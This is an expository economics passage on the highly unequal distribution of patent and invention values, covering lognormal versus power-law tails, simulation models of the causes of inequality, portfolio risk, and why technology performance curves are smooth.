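Kogan and colleagues' share-price estimates of patent value depend heavily on company size, so a power-law tail in the estimates could come from company sizes alone. Many studies find that company sizes have a tail index near 1, although Bottazzi and colleagues doubt how well those studies measured it.

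### How many patents it would take

The money data are not enough to distinguish the two tails. Suppose patent values are exactly lognormal and a researcher compares the lognormal with the best-fitting power law on the top quarter. The lognormal's log-likelihood advantage averages about 0.022 per patent, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 across patents. The ratio R / (s√n) therefore averages about −0.12 × √n, whatever the lognormal's σ.

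The tail needs about 185 patents, or 740 in the whole sample, for a typical test result to reach −1.64. For the test to reach that value four times in five, the tail needs about 420 patents, or 1,700 in the whole sample. With the cut-off at the top tenth, where a power law is more plausible, these numbers rise to about 860 and 8,600.

The German interviews covered 81 patents from roughly the top tenth, for which a typical ratio would be about −0.8. Harvard had 118 licensed bundles in total. PatVal is nearly large enough, but its values are grouped into classes, which weakens the test, and they include errors that the calculation ignores. The start-up and university data have between 100 and 300 cases in the tail, and the test would be conclusive only some of the time.

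These samples show that a pure power law doesn't fit the whole range of patent values, and that the values are very unequal whether the tail is lognormal or power-law. But they are too small to show how values are distributed within the top 1%, so any estimate of the chance that an invention is worth thousands of times the average needs to be calculated under both forms.

When the data can't distinguish between two distributions, Clauset and colleagues advise researchers to ask whether there is a reason, such as a known mechanism, to expect one of them. For inventions, that means looking at how their values come about.

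## Processes that make the values of inventions so unequal

Economists and physicists have proposed several processes that could make the values of inventions unequal. Some produce a lognormal distribution and others a power law, and simulations show how much inequality each can generate.

### Many random multipliers

The profit from the pump seal in the first section depends on how much water utilities pump, how much electricity each seal saves, how many utilities buy it, how much of the saving the firm can charge for, and how long rivals take to copy it. These factors multiply, so if a competitor takes half the customers, profit halves whatever the other factors are. The logarithm of the profit is the sum of the logarithms of the factors, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve, so the profit itself tends towards a lognormal distribution.

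The value of inventions can be very unequal even if none of the factors that determine it is extreme. Suppose value is the product of five independent lognormal factors, each with a σ of 0.9, so that any one of them is often at least 2.5 times its median. The product then has a σ of 0.9 × √5 = 2.0, and the top tenth of inventions hold about three quarters of the value.

The same reasoning applies to a value that changes by a random percentage each month. Economists call this a Gibrat process, after Robert Gibrat, who first proposed it. If V₀ is the starting value and each ε is one month's multiplier, the value after T months is

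V_T = V₀ × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × ε_T.

Here σ grows with the square root of the number of months, so values become steadily more unequal even if no company has a lasting advantage.

Scherer and colleagues tested this idea on their sample of stock-market flotations. Among the 53 companies that survived until the end of 1995, monthly changes in share price had an average standard deviation of 18.6 percent. The researchers simulated 100 companies that each started at $1,000 and grew by an average of 1.03 percent a month, with random variation of the same standard deviation.

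| Months | Top-tenth share | Rank-plot slope, all companies | Slope, top 25 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31% | 0.93 | 2.29 |
| 48 | 49% | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| 72 | 58% | 0.51 | 1.07 |
| 96 | 62% | 0.47 | 1.09 |
| 120 | 67% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

In the real sample, the top tenth of companies held 62 percent of the value at the end of 1995. The slope for the 53 surviving companies fell from 0.96 in 1987 to 0.47 in 1995, much as in the simulation. The match is looser among the most valuable companies, where the slope was 0.72 in 1995 against a simulated 1.00. That slope was estimated from only 13 companies, and the gap is about one standard error.

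If the gap is real, differences in volatility between companies could explain it. The simulation gave every company the same volatility, but the real standard deviations ranged from 10.1 to 30.8 percent a month. Over ten years, the least volatile company would have a σ of about 1.1 and the most volatile a σ above 3. A mixture of the two has a heavier tail than a single lognormal with an average σ.

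The simulation also shows how easily luck can be mistaken for a lasting advantage, such as better products. Three of the top four companies at the end had already been among the top 13 after 48 months, although the company in second place at that point finished 28th. In the real data, only six of the 53 companies significantly continued an early upward trend. One was Microsoft, which Scherer and colleagues thought almost certainly had a true advantage because IBM had chosen its operating system early on.

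This is good evidence about returns to investors but weaker evidence about inventions. Share prices move mostly in response to surprises, so they would look close to random for almost any listed company. A patent's value may also change far fewer times. Pakes estimated from patent renewals that owners learned nearly all they would learn about a patent's value in the first few years.

### Chains of stages

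A research project has to pass several risky stages to succeed, which might explain the inequality without any multipliers. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his students measured the chances of passing each stage at 16 chemical, drug, electronics and petroleum companies. An average project had a 0.57 chance of meeting its technical goals. A technical success had a 0.65 chance of reaching the market, and a marketed product had a 0.74 chance of earning the return the company required. The chance of passing all three stages was 0.57 × 0.65 × 0.74 = 0.27. Out of 100 projects, about 43 would fail technically, 20 would work but never reach the market, 10 would sell but earn too little, and 27 would succeed.

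Scherer and colleagues gave each of 156 hypothetical firms three random probabilities centred on Mansfield's averages, then multiplied them together and by a profit potential of 1,000, which was the same for every firm. The top tenth of firms earned only 23.8 percent of the profits. The rank plot for the top quarter had a slope of 4.33, far steeper than the 0.4 to 1.4 in the real data on patents, start-ups and drugs.

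A cap on earnings explains the result. No firm can earn more than 1,000, and the average is about 270, so the top tenth can hold at most about 37 percent of total earnings. The same limit would apply to actual passes and failures, because about 27 projects in 100 would earn the full 1,000, and any ten of those 27 would hold about 37 percent.

Lower odds of success would raise the top-tenth share, as in the earlier example of failed drug candidates, but the successful projects would still all be worth the same. Stages can explain why so many inventions are worth nothing, but not why one successful invention is worth a thousand times more than another. Scherer and colleagues suggested that Mansfield's projects, most of them from large established companies, may have been less risky than the inventions in their own data, and may also have differed in size.

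### Unequal markets and the number of rivals

Scherer and colleagues then built a more detailed model. Each innovation opens a market with a certain yearly profit potential, and several firms race to develop a product for it. Earlier entrants get larger market shares. When more than about three equal firms split the market, they start to compete on price, which reduces the total profit. Eventually a newer technology makes the product obsolete. Each run simulated 120 innovations and recorded the profits of the first firm to enter each market, discounted at 10 percent a year.

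They varied two assumptions in particular. The profit potentials were either spread evenly, mostly between $100 and $1,000, or as unequal as the profits of 298 American manufacturing industries in 1987, where the top tenth of industries earned 45 percent of the total. The number of firms in each race was either about five, whatever the size of the market, or rose with the potential profit.

| Profit potentials | Number of firms | Runs | Top-tenth share | Slope, top quarter |
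|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Rises with the potential | 4 | 23–25% | 2.8–3.4 |
| Even | Independent of it | 4 | 24–27% | 2.8–4.2 |
| Unequal | Rises with the potential | 6 | 26–40% | 1.5–2.7 |
| Unequal | Independent of it | 6 | 32–55% | 1.1–2.2 |

Only five of the 20 runs came close to real data, and all five combined unequal markets with a number of firms that did not depend on market size. In two of those five, the top tenth held more than half of the profits, close to the 48 to 55 percent share for new drugs.

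Competition reduces inequality if more valuable markets attract more rivals. In the model, four equal firms together keep about 44 percent of a market's potential and lose the rest to price competition. If a market with four times the potential attracts four firms instead of one, each earns only about 44 percent of what a lone firm would earn in the smaller market.

Scherer and colleagues offered two reasons why companies might not crowd into the most profitable markets. Companies may find it too hard to predict which markets will be large, and their specialised skills may keep them out of markets they know will be large. For the second reason, Scherer and colleagues cited Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn's study of rivalry in drug development, which found that firms' capabilities differ in this way.

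The model explains less than it seems to, because the top tenth of markets already held 45 percent of the potential profit. Only two runs ended with a higher share. In the model, inequality among firms therefore comes mostly from inequality among the markets they enter, and the model doesn't explain why some markets are so much larger than others.

None of the runs was as unequal as single patents or licence bundles, where the top tenth held between 81 and 93 percent. Scherer and colleagues tried 20 more runs with random yearly changes in market share, stronger advantages for the first entrant and a different formula for dividing the market, but none of these changes made profits consistently more unequal. Counting the second entrant's profits as well as the first's raised the highest share slightly, to 56 percent.

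If both distributions are lognormal, getting from 55 percent to the 84 percent in Harvard's royalties would take another independent factor with a σ of about 1.8, so that values of the factor six times the median, or a sixth of it, would be common. Two candidates are the division of a product's profit among its patents and the quality of the invention, which has no separate term in the model.

### Citations that attract more citations

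Patent citations can become unequal because inventors and examiners are more likely to cite patents that others have already cited. Network researchers call this *preferential attachment*. In the usual model, a patent that is t years old and has k citations receives new ones at a rate of

A(t) × (k^α + f₀),

where A(t) is the effect of age, f₀ allows uncited patents to receive a first citation, and α is the strength of the feedback. With α = 1, doubling the number of citations roughly doubles the rate at which new ones arrive. With α = 1.19, it increases the rate about 2.3 times, so the leaders pull further ahead.

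Estimates of α are close to 1 or slightly above it. Csárdi, Strandburg and colleagues, in *Modeling innovation by a kinetic description of the patent citation system*, estimated it at 1.19 from more than two million American patents and found that it had been rising since 1991. Higham, Governale and colleagues (2016), in *Fame and Obsolescence*, found values between 1.13 and 1.20 when they analyzed American patents from 1998 separately by technology.

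The feedback weakens as a patent ages, though researchers disagree about how quickly. Csárdi and colleagues found that attention to a patent peaks after about 15 months and then declines as a power of age, with an exponent of 1.6. Higham and colleagues, who corrected for growth in the number of patents, found an exponential decline with a lifetime of five to six years. Between the ages of 10 and 20, a patent's citation rate would fall to about a sixth under the exponential and, if the office granted patents at a steady pace, to about a third under the power law.

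Valverde, Solé and colleagues, in *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks*, studied about 2.8 million American patents and found that linear feedback (α = 1) and an ageing effect that first rises and then falls were consistent with the data. The share of patents with exactly k citations was proportional to

(k + 19.46)^(−4.55).

This distribution, called an extended power law, behaves like a power law with a tail index of 3.55 for patents with many more than 19 citations. That index is within the range of 3 to 5 that Silverberg and Verspagen found for citations. At lower counts, the distribution falls more slowly. As the threshold rises from 10 to 100 citations, the share of patents above it falls about 140-fold, compared with about 3,500-fold under a pure power law with the same index.

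Sanditov asked whether feedback alone could produce the unequal distribution of citations among patents that started out equal. His model treats each patent as a bin and each new citation as a ball, which is more likely to land in a bin that already contains many. For 50,263 American patents from 1989, linear feedback matched the number of patents with few citations but produced too few patents with many. Stronger feedback, with an exponent α of 1.26, fitted well up to about 150 citations, which covered 99.98 percent of the patents. The best value for European patents was 1.3. The model includes no differences in quality, apart from the few citations that some patents received in their first year.

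A better patent would also receive citations early and keep receiving them, so a good fit does not show that patents start out equal. Higham, Governale and colleagues (2019), in *Ex-ante measure of patent quality reveals intrinsic fitness for citation-network growth*, tried to separate the two explanations. They combined 13 characteristics known when a patent is granted, such as the number of claims, the number of inventors and the earlier work it cites, into a score for how likely others are to cite it. When they divided each patent's citation rate by its score, the feedback was much weaker just after the grant, and α was still 20 to 30 percent lower in the long run.

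If α is about 1.15 without the correction, that reduction would bring it to between 0.8 and 0.9. With α below 1, the feedback in Sanditov's model would eventually even out the citations among patents that started equal, so lasting inequality would have to come from differences between the patents themselves. Higham and colleagues call their score a noisy and conservative estimate, so the true reduction may be larger. However, the score reflects more than the quality of the idea, because a company that expects a patent to be profitable may pay for more claims and a more thorough search of earlier work.

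### Search among linked technologies

Silverberg and Verspagen proposed a process in which an invention's importance depends on what it connects to. Sanditov quotes their example of the bicycle, which needed pneumatic tyres, ball bearings and the precision machinery to make them.

*A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces* (2005) represents technologies as cells in a grid, with better-performing ones higher up. Chance determines which cells are possible. Researchers search at random near the best technologies in use, and a new technology becomes usable only if it touches one that is already in use. If the best technology in use is in row 10, and researchers have worked out designs in rows 12 to 15 that nothing yet connects to it, finding the missing cell in row 11 raises the best available performance by five rows. Finding a cell elsewhere might raise it by one row or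 none.

The size of the jumps depends on the share of cells that are possible. If that share is too low, no path leads upwards and progress eventually stops. On a large square grid where each cell touches four others, a path to the top first becomes likely when about 59 percent of cells are possible. Near that critical share, the sizes of innovations are highly unequal and their distribution may resemble a power law. The earlier working paper, *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, describes a power law with infinite variance near the critical share and a lognormal distribution above it.

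In a later version, firms do the searching and some technologies are harder to develop than others. If firms stay in one part of the grid, innovation sizes are roughly lognormal. If they move towards areas of recent progress, the sizes follow a power law with a slope of about 1 over at least a hundredfold range. Researchers crowding into promising areas could therefore turn a lognormal tail into a power law, even if the available ideas stay the same.

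The sizes in this model are gains in technical performance, not monetary value. They come from simulations, and nobody knows how close real technologies are to the critical share. The model shows how very large technical jumps could arise, but not how often they do.

### How much comes from the idea

Companies usually go public only after showing that a product works, so the inequality that developed in the flotation sample came largely from how buyers and regulators responded. Those responses are external to the idea, as are the number of rivals, the order of entry and the size of the market. Technical failure, an invention's place among related technologies and the quality that Higham and colleagues tried to score depend more on the idea itself.

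If the profit potentials of manufacturing industries are lognormal, a top-tenth share of 45 percent implies a σ of about 1.16. When independent factors multiply, the squares of their σ values add up. If the value of inventions has a σ of 2, differences in market size would therefore account for roughly 1.16² / 2², or about a third, of the variance in the logarithm of value. The share could be higher, because most innovations serve narrower markets than a whole industry. If the quality of ideas accounted for another third, its σ would also be about 1.16, and if only quality varied, the top tenth of inventions would hold 45 percent of the total value instead of 76 percent.

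The heavy tail in value may be even weaker evidence about the ideas themselves. When independent factors multiply and only one has a power-law tail, the product has a power-law tail with the same index. Market sizes could therefore give the money value of inventions a power-law tail even if the technical improvements were lognormal or had no heavy tail.

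## How much of a total the largest invention accounts for

The top tenth of patents can hold most of a collection's value without any single patent holding much of it. In a collection of a million, the top tenth is 100,000 patents, which can share 80 percent of the value without any of them holding even 1 percent. The top tenth of 100 patents is only ten, and one of those may also hold much of the total. All the totals here are sums of money, since technical improvements combine differently.

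### The largest of many lognormal patents

In the lognormal fitted earlier to French electronics patents (σ = 2.12), the top tenth of patents account for 80 percent of the total value. The largest patent's share depends on how many patents there are.

In multiples of the median, the mean value is e^(2.12²/2) = 9.46, so 100 patents have an expected total of 946. If a fraction p of all patents exceeds some value, the chance that all 100 fall below it is (1 − p)^100, which is one half when p is about 0.69 percent. On a bell curve, 0.69 percent of cases lie more than 2.462 standard deviations above the middle, so the largest of the 100 has an even chance of exceeding e^(2.12 × 2.462), or about 185. That is about a fifth of 946.

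With a million patents, p is 0.69 in a million, which corresponds to 4.83 standard deviations. The typical largest patent is then worth about 27,800, or 0.3 percent of the expected total of 9.46 million. Increasing the number of patents 10,000-fold, from 100 to a million, raises the value of the typical largest patent only 150-fold.

A fifth is slightly too low for a typical set of 100, because a few sets with an extremely valuable patent raise the expected total. If the largest patent is worth 185, the other 99 average about 6 and the total is about 783, so the largest holds 24 percent. The same effect appears in electric currents through thin insulating layers, where the total current is a sum of lognormal terms. Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou found in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables* that such sums approach the number of terms times the mean only when the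 number of terms is surprisingly large.

### The largest patent under a power law

For a power law with a tail index α above 1, the mean is α/(α − 1) times the minimum value, and the largest of n cases is typically about (n/0.69)^(1/α) times the minimum. With α = 3, the lower end of the range that Silverberg and Verspagen found for citations, the largest of a million cases is typically about 113 times the minimum. The expected total is 1.5 million times the minimum, so the largest case typically accounts for less than 0.01 percent of the total.

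This method fails when α is below 1, because there is no finite mean to multiply by n. We can instead compare the largest patent with the others. If the rank plot is straight, the patent at rank k is worth roughly k^(−1/α) of the top one. With α = 0.7, close to Silverberg and Verspagen's estimate for monetary value, the second patent is worth about 37 percent of the top one, the third 21 percent and the tenth 4 percent. These fractions shrink so fast that their sum stays below 3 however many patents we add. With α = 3, the second patent is worth 79 percent of the top one and the thousandth still 10 percent, so as we add patents the sum grows without limit and the top patent's share shrinks towards zero.

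The exact average takes a few more steps:

1. Suppose the largest patent is worth m. The others are then random draws from the part of the power law below m.
2. Adding up that part of the curve shows that, for α below 1, each of the others is worth on average about α/(1 − α) × m × P(X > m).
3. There are about n of them, and n × P(X > m) averages about 1, because the largest of n cases sits roughly where one case in n would be.
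4. Together the others are therefore worth about α/(1 − α) times the largest. Adding the largest itself gives an expected ratio of total to largest of 1 + α/(1 − α), which equals 1/(1 − α).

With α = 0.7 the ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, credits this limit to Bingham and Teugels (1981). He also cites O'Brien's 1980 theorem that the largest item's share shrinks to zero if and only if the mean is finite.

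| Distribution | Top-tenth share | Largest of 100 | Largest of 10,000 | Largest of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 2.12 | 80% | 20% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 22% | 3.5% | 0.16% | 0.008% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 46% | 9% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Power law, α = 0.7 | approaches 100% | 34% | 31% | 30% |

Where the mean is finite, the table shows the typical largest value divided by the expected total. For α = 0.7, where the mean is infinite, it shows one divided by the expected ratio of the total to the largest value. That ratio is 2.9 for 100 patents and 3.3 for a million.

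The figures for α = 0.7 understate the average share. If the ratio of total value to the largest patent's value is 2 in one collection and 5 in another, the average ratio is 3.5, which corresponds to a share of 29 percent. But the largest patents' shares are 50 and 20 percent, which average 35 percent. Under the distribution that Nguyen derives for the ratio, the largest patent's average share at α = 0.7 is about 45 percent.

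Among a million patents, the most valuable one accounts for a slightly larger share of the total value under the power law with α = 1.5 than under the lognormal, even though the top tenth of patents accounts for a far smaller share under the power law.

### Portfolios whose average does not settle

When α is below 1, holding many projects does not cancel out good and bad luck as an investor would normally expect, because the total value of n patents grows roughly as n^(1/α) and the average as n^(1/α − 1). At α = 0.7, a portfolio with a hundred times as many patents typically has an average about seven times as high. The average also stays just as uncertain relative to its size, because a single patent still makes up a third or more of the total.

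Scherer and colleagues found tail slopes below 1 in their data on patents, licences and start-ups, and concluded that reducing risk by forming ever larger portfolios is "problematic". However, they thought a lognormal fits most of the data best, so this is a warning about what a pure power law would imply.

Scherer and Harhoff similarly concluded that a research programme often needs many projects to be fairly confident of a notable success, but that much of the variability remains even with a large number. For example, if a notable success means a project in the top 1 percent, 300 independent projects have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, but the value of that project remains very uncertain.

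Didier Sornette, a physicist, argued that a very low index would give large companies an advantage. *Economy of Scales in R&D with Block-Busters* puts the index for drugs at about 2/3, so the typical total for N products grows as N^1.5. Two companies with 100 products each would have a typical total of 1,000 units apiece, while a merged company with 200 products would have about 2,830.

In any given year, the merged company sells exactly what the two would have sold separately. The typical total rises because the best-selling product is now always in the same portfolio, whereas before the merger one company would have had a lucky year and the other a poor one. The merged company is therefore more likely to cover its costs, but an investor who already owned both companies would see no extra sales.

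Sornette's figure of 2/3 also conflicts with the downward curve that Scherer found in the rank plot for drug profits. Sornette replied that subtracting a fixed production and marketing cost from each drug's sales would bend a straight plot this way. But the figures Scherer used were calculated with the same percentage margin for every drug, which moves the whole plot sideways without bending it.

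### Films as a stand-in for research

Few organisations record what their research eventually earned. In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber used film revenues instead, reasoning that films also depend on talent, investment, technology and luck. *Jurassic Park* took more than $868 million in cinemas in 1993, *The Fugitive* took $349 million, and the film ranked 100th took about $23 million. The tail index for that year's top 100 films was 1.3 ± 0.1. For the 20 or so most successful films of each year from 1977 to 1994, it was about 1.5.

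They drew an implication for how companies value research. A research project resembles a financial option, since a limited payment now gives a company the right, but not the duty, to invest in production later. Some drug companies had priced projects with the Black–Scholes–Merton formula, the standard method for financial options. The formula assumes bell-curve uncertainty and needs a variance. With an index below 2 the variance is infinite, so any estimate of it keeps rising as data accumulate. At an index of 1.5, a thousand times as many cases would typically give an estimate ten times as high. This is an objection to the formula but not to treating research as an option, since Pakes's renewal model, for example, values options without the formula.

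Their work also implies that the benefits of research arrive in bursts, so studies covering a few decades can't measure them reliably. In their model, a country spends 1 percent of its national income on research every year. The return is that spending times a productivity of one half times a random number v, which follows a power law with an index of 1.3 and a minimum of 1. National income therefore changes by (0.5v − 1) percent a year, and because v averages about 4, growth averages about 1 percent.

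In the simulation, national income falls in 59 percent of years, though never by more than 0.5 percent. It grows faster than the average in about one year in six, and by more than 5 percent in about one year in 25. The series appears to have economic cycles, although each year's draw is independent of the last. Scherer also suggested that the skewness of profits might have real effects on the business cycle.

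The model exaggerates these swings because it uses a single draw for a country's research in a year, while a real country adds up the returns on thousands of projects. With an index of 1.3, the average is finite, and the swings shrink relative to the total in proportion to n^(−0.23), where n is the number of projects. With 10,000 independent projects, they would be about an eighth as large as with one. Films are also only an analogy, and their index of 1.3 to 1.5 is well above the estimates of 0.6 to 1 for the money value of inventions.

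Sornette and Zajdenweber also considered an index below 1, where adding projects would not reduce the relative swings. For an index of 2/3, they wrote that the largest discovery would account for about a fifth of all the wealth that research had ever created. That figure is too low, because 1/(1 − α) is 3 at that index, which implies a share of at least a third. A later paper by Sornette gives one third.

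### The limit set by the size of the economy

The size of the economy caps the value of any invention, so the average value per invention must stabilize in a large enough portfolio. Whether this matters in practice depends on how many patents that takes.

Suppose patent values follow a power law with α = 0.7, from a minimum of €10,000 up to a ceiling of €100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. The ceiling is ten billion times the minimum, so a portfolio would need about (10¹⁰)^0.7, or ten million, patents before its most valuable one was likely to come near the ceiling. No company has nearly that many, so every real portfolio would behave as if the mean were infinite.

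A lower ceiling on patent value affects smaller collections. If no patent could be worth more than €100 billion, the largest would come near the limit in a collection of about 80,000 patents. The mean would be about €2.9 million, and the largest of a million patents would hold around 3 percent of the total instead of 30. The ceiling therefore makes it easier for a patent office to estimate the total value of the patents it has granted, but makes little difference to a company with a few thousand patents.

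### How many patents a portfolio needs

For a lognormal, Romeo and colleagues give the standard deviation as a multiple of the mean:

C = √(e^(σ²) − 1).

With σ = 2.12, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, C, is about 9.4. The average value of n independent patents has a standard error of C/√n times the mean, which is 94 percent of the mean for 100 patents, 30 percent for 1,000 and 9.4 percent for 10,000. This supports Scherer and Harhoff's warning for most real programmes, even if the tail index is not below 1.

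Suppose a company wants its average to fall within 10 percent of the true mean 19 times out of 20. On a bell curve that margin equals 1.96 standard errors, so

1.96 × 9.4 / √n = 0.10,

which gives n of about 34,000. With σ = 1.5, close to the renewal estimates for Britain and Germany, the company would need about 3,300. If the standard deviation were only 30 percent of the mean, 35 would be enough.

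The company could easily conclude too early that it had found the right average. With σ = 2.12, half of the sum of squared values, which determines the standard deviation, comes from the top one in 90,000 patents. A portfolio of 34,000 has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. If it includes none, the company will underestimate the spread of patent values and calculate too narrow a margin of error.

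If the tail is a power law, portfolios have to be larger still. With α = 0.7 and the €100 billion ceiling, the same 10 percent margin requires about 3 million patents, roughly as many as there are in the share-price data for American companies from 1926 to 2019. With α between 1 and 2 and no ceiling, the average converges, but the error shrinks only as n^(−(1 − 1/α)), where n is the number of patents. At α = 1.5, cutting the error to a tenth requires 1,000 times as many patents, compared with 100 times as many under a lognormal.

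*How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) compares distributions by how many cases each needs to match the stability of 30 bell-curve cases. It gives 543 for a power law with an index of 3, and more than a billion times as many for one with an index of about 1.14, at which the top fifth of cases holds 80 percent of the value. Both figures look too high, because the paper's approximate formula does not match its own definition. Applying the definition directly gives about 70 cases for the index of 3 and around two million for 1.14, which is still more than nearly any portfolio contains.

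Taleb also argues that the choice between a power law and a lognormal with a high σ has little practical significance for the distribution of wealth, because the two behave much alike. That is a fair conclusion for portfolios of a few hundred patents, but the choice matters a great deal for a whole country's patents. The most valuable of a million patents accounts for about a hundred times as large a share of the total value under a power law with α = 0.7 as under the lognormal.

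All these sample sizes hold only if patents succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true within one company. If a tenth of the variance in the logarithm of value comes from something all the patents share, such as demand in a single market, then with σ = 2.12 the standard error never falls below about 75 percent of the mean, however many patents the company adds in that market. To reduce it further, the company would have to spread its research across different markets.

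## Why performance curves are smooth when inventions are unequal

A few inventions earn most of the money, yet the cost and speed of many technologies improve along smooth lines. A *performance curve* plots such a measure against time or cumulative output. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) traces the use of these curves in manufacturing to a 1936 study of aircraft costs by T. P. Wright. In the usual form, cost is proportional to y^(−b), where y is cumulative output and b measures how quickly cost falls as output grows. With a typical b of 0.32, the 200th aircraft costs 80 percent as much as the 100th.

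Some of the smoothness comes from the way analysts draw the curves. On a logarithmic plot covering a thousandfold fall in cost, a sudden improvement by a factor of 1.2 takes up less than 3 percent of the height. There are several explanations for the rest, and more than one can apply at once.

### Large values from small gains

The social value of a cost-saving invention is roughly the percentage it saves times the spending it applies to. The table compares the pump seal from the first section with two other imaginary inventions.

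| Invention | Saving | Yearly spending it applies to | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better catalyst for oil refineries | 2% | €300 billion | €6 billion |
| Pump seal | 20% | €500 million | €100 million |
| New way to make a rare laboratory chemical | 90% | €1 million | €900,000 |

The catalyst is worth more than 6,000 times as much as the laboratory process, although it brings the smallest improvement. Its 2 percent gain would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary year's progress on a curve of refining costs. The laboratory process cuts costs tenfold, but few people would draw a curve for that chemical.

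The same holds for a whole population of inventions. Suppose the median invention saves 1 percent and savings are lognormal with a σ of 1. Suppose also that spending on the affected products is independent of the savings and lognormal with a σ of 1.73. The value of the inventions then has a σ of 2, as in the lognormal fitted to the survey of European inventors, but only one invention in a thousand saves more than about 22 percent.

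Some valuable inventions are also large technical advances, and the next question is why even they often leave little trace in a curve.

### Searching for a better idea

*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) explained performance curves as the result of random search through a fixed set of possibilities. In this account, engineers try one method after another and keep the cheapest they have found.

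If a single component's possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new method beats the current cost c with probability c, and a cheaper method costs c/2 on average. Each trial therefore lowers the cost by c²/2 on average. As the cost falls, successes become rarer and smaller in absolute terms, and the average cost after t trials is exactly 1/(1 + t). Halving the cost takes about as many further trials as engineers have already made, which gives the straight line on logarithmic axes. Muth's theory also fits the slow early progress, irregular steps and eventual end to cost reduction seen in real curves.

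Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, applied the idea of search to a whole economy. Researchers draw ideas from a distribution, and an idea earns a patent only if it is a *record*, meaning that it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The working paper behind the article, Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, contains most of the following derivation for one product, or one line of search:

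1. Suppose researchers have tried K ideas. Each is equally likely to be the best so far, so the latest one is a record with probability 1/K.
2. If the cumulative number of ideas grows at a rate g, researchers try gK new ideas a year. Multiplying by 1/K gives g records a year. This holds for any distribution of ideas.
3. Now suppose the quality of ideas follows a power law with tail index α, and the current record is x. An idea exceeds x with a probability proportional to x^(−α), and exceeds r times x with a probability proportional to (rx)^(−α). Dividing the second by the first, a new record beats the old one by a factor of r or more with probability r^(−α).
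4. The logarithm of that factor averages 1/α. With g records a year, the logarithm of performance grows on average by g/α a year.

The current record x cancels out in the third step, so a new record brings the same proportional gain on average however advanced the technology already is. Kortum proved that only the power law has this property. He needed it to explain how productivity had kept rising while American inventors obtained roughly as many patents each year as decades earlier, even though the number of researchers had grown dramatically. In his model, a growing number of researchers produces a constant flow of records, each of which improves on the last by the same percentage on average.

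The money value of a record, however, rises with the size of the economy, because a given percentage improvement applies to more output. In Kortum's steady state, the average value of a new patent grows at the same rate as the population. With population growth of 1 percent a year, that average would double in about 70 years, even though the technical improvements were no larger.

### Why one line is jumpy and many are smooth

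If the number of ideas grows by 5 percent a year, a single line of search produces a record about once every 20 years, and the chance of no record in a given decade is about 61 percent. With α = 3, performance grows by an average of about 1.7 percent a year, but in jumps. Half of the records improve on the previous one by at least 26 percent, and one in ten more than doubles it.

The curve for a single line would therefore be a staircase with long, uneven steps. In Kortum's model, the economy makes a continuum of products, each with its own search, and the jumps average out across them. For a finite number of independent lines with equal weight, the spread of total growth is a multiple of its average:

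standard deviation / mean = √(2 / (m × g × T)),

where m is the number of lines and T the number of years. The product m × g × T is the expected number of records, and the tail index has dropped out. Over a decade with g at 5 percent, the spread is 200 percent of the average for one line, 20 percent for 100 lines and 10 percent for 400. A single year is much noisier, because even 400 lines produce only about 20 records in a year.

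Far fewer lines are needed than the millions of patents needed in the previous section for a stable average value under a heavy power law. This is because successive improvements multiply, so their logarithms add. A gain of 25 percent followed by one of 10 percent raises performance by a factor of 1.25 × 1.1, or 1.375. If improvement factors follow a power law, the average of their logarithms converges for any tail index, even one below 1, where an average of money values would not.

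No single record then dominates. Among 100 records, the largest accounts on average for about 5 percent of the total gain in logarithms, whereas the top patent in a collection of 100 with α = 0.7 accounts for roughly a third or more of the total value. The largest record matters more within one line, because a million ideas produce only about 14 records there, and the largest of 14 accounts for about 23 percent of the gain.

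Records might also come faster than once in 20 years. Under Kortum's basic assumptions, a constant number of researchers would find records ever more rarely, because they would keep searching among ideas that are mostly worse than the best existing one. *Innovation as a search process*, a lecture note on the model, points out that researchers learn where to look as the state of the art improves, and it sets the worst possible new idea at a fixed fraction of the current best. With α = 3 and a fraction of one half, one idea in eight would be a record, however many ideas had come before. Even a single line with a few ideas a year would then improve fairly steadily.

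### Thinner tails and smaller steps

A power law is a strong assumption about how good ideas can get. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) also considers other distributions. After K ideas, the chance that the next one is a record is about 1/K whatever the distribution, but if the tail is thinner than a power law's, each record brings a smaller proportional gain than the last.

The exponential distribution is the simplest example. Once the record is well into the tail, the next one exceeds it by a fixed amount on average, which becomes a smaller percentage of the record as the record rises. The table gives the average proportional gain from the next record when only one idea in 1,000, or one in a million, would exceed the current one.

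| Distribution of ideas | Record at one in 1,000 | Record at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Power law, α = 10 | 11% | 11% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 37% | 24% |
| Exponential | 14% | 7% |

If the values of ideas followed an exponential distribution and the number of ideas grew at a constant rate, growth in performance would slow towards zero. Jones showed that growth can still be steady if ideas are combinations of ingredients. N ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, make 2^N possible recipes. If N grows at a steady percentage rate, the number of recipes grows so fast that the best one also improves at a steady percentage rate.

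Suppose researchers have examined every recipe that can be made from 100 ingredients and add two ingredients a year. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which yields about 1.4 records a year. Each record improves on the last by about 1.4 percent, so performance grows by 2 percent a year. With 1,000 ingredients and 20 new ones a year, there are about 14 records a year, each an improvement of 0.14 percent, and performance still grows by 2 percent. Under this model, even a single line of search would have a smooth curve, and the curve would get smoother with time.

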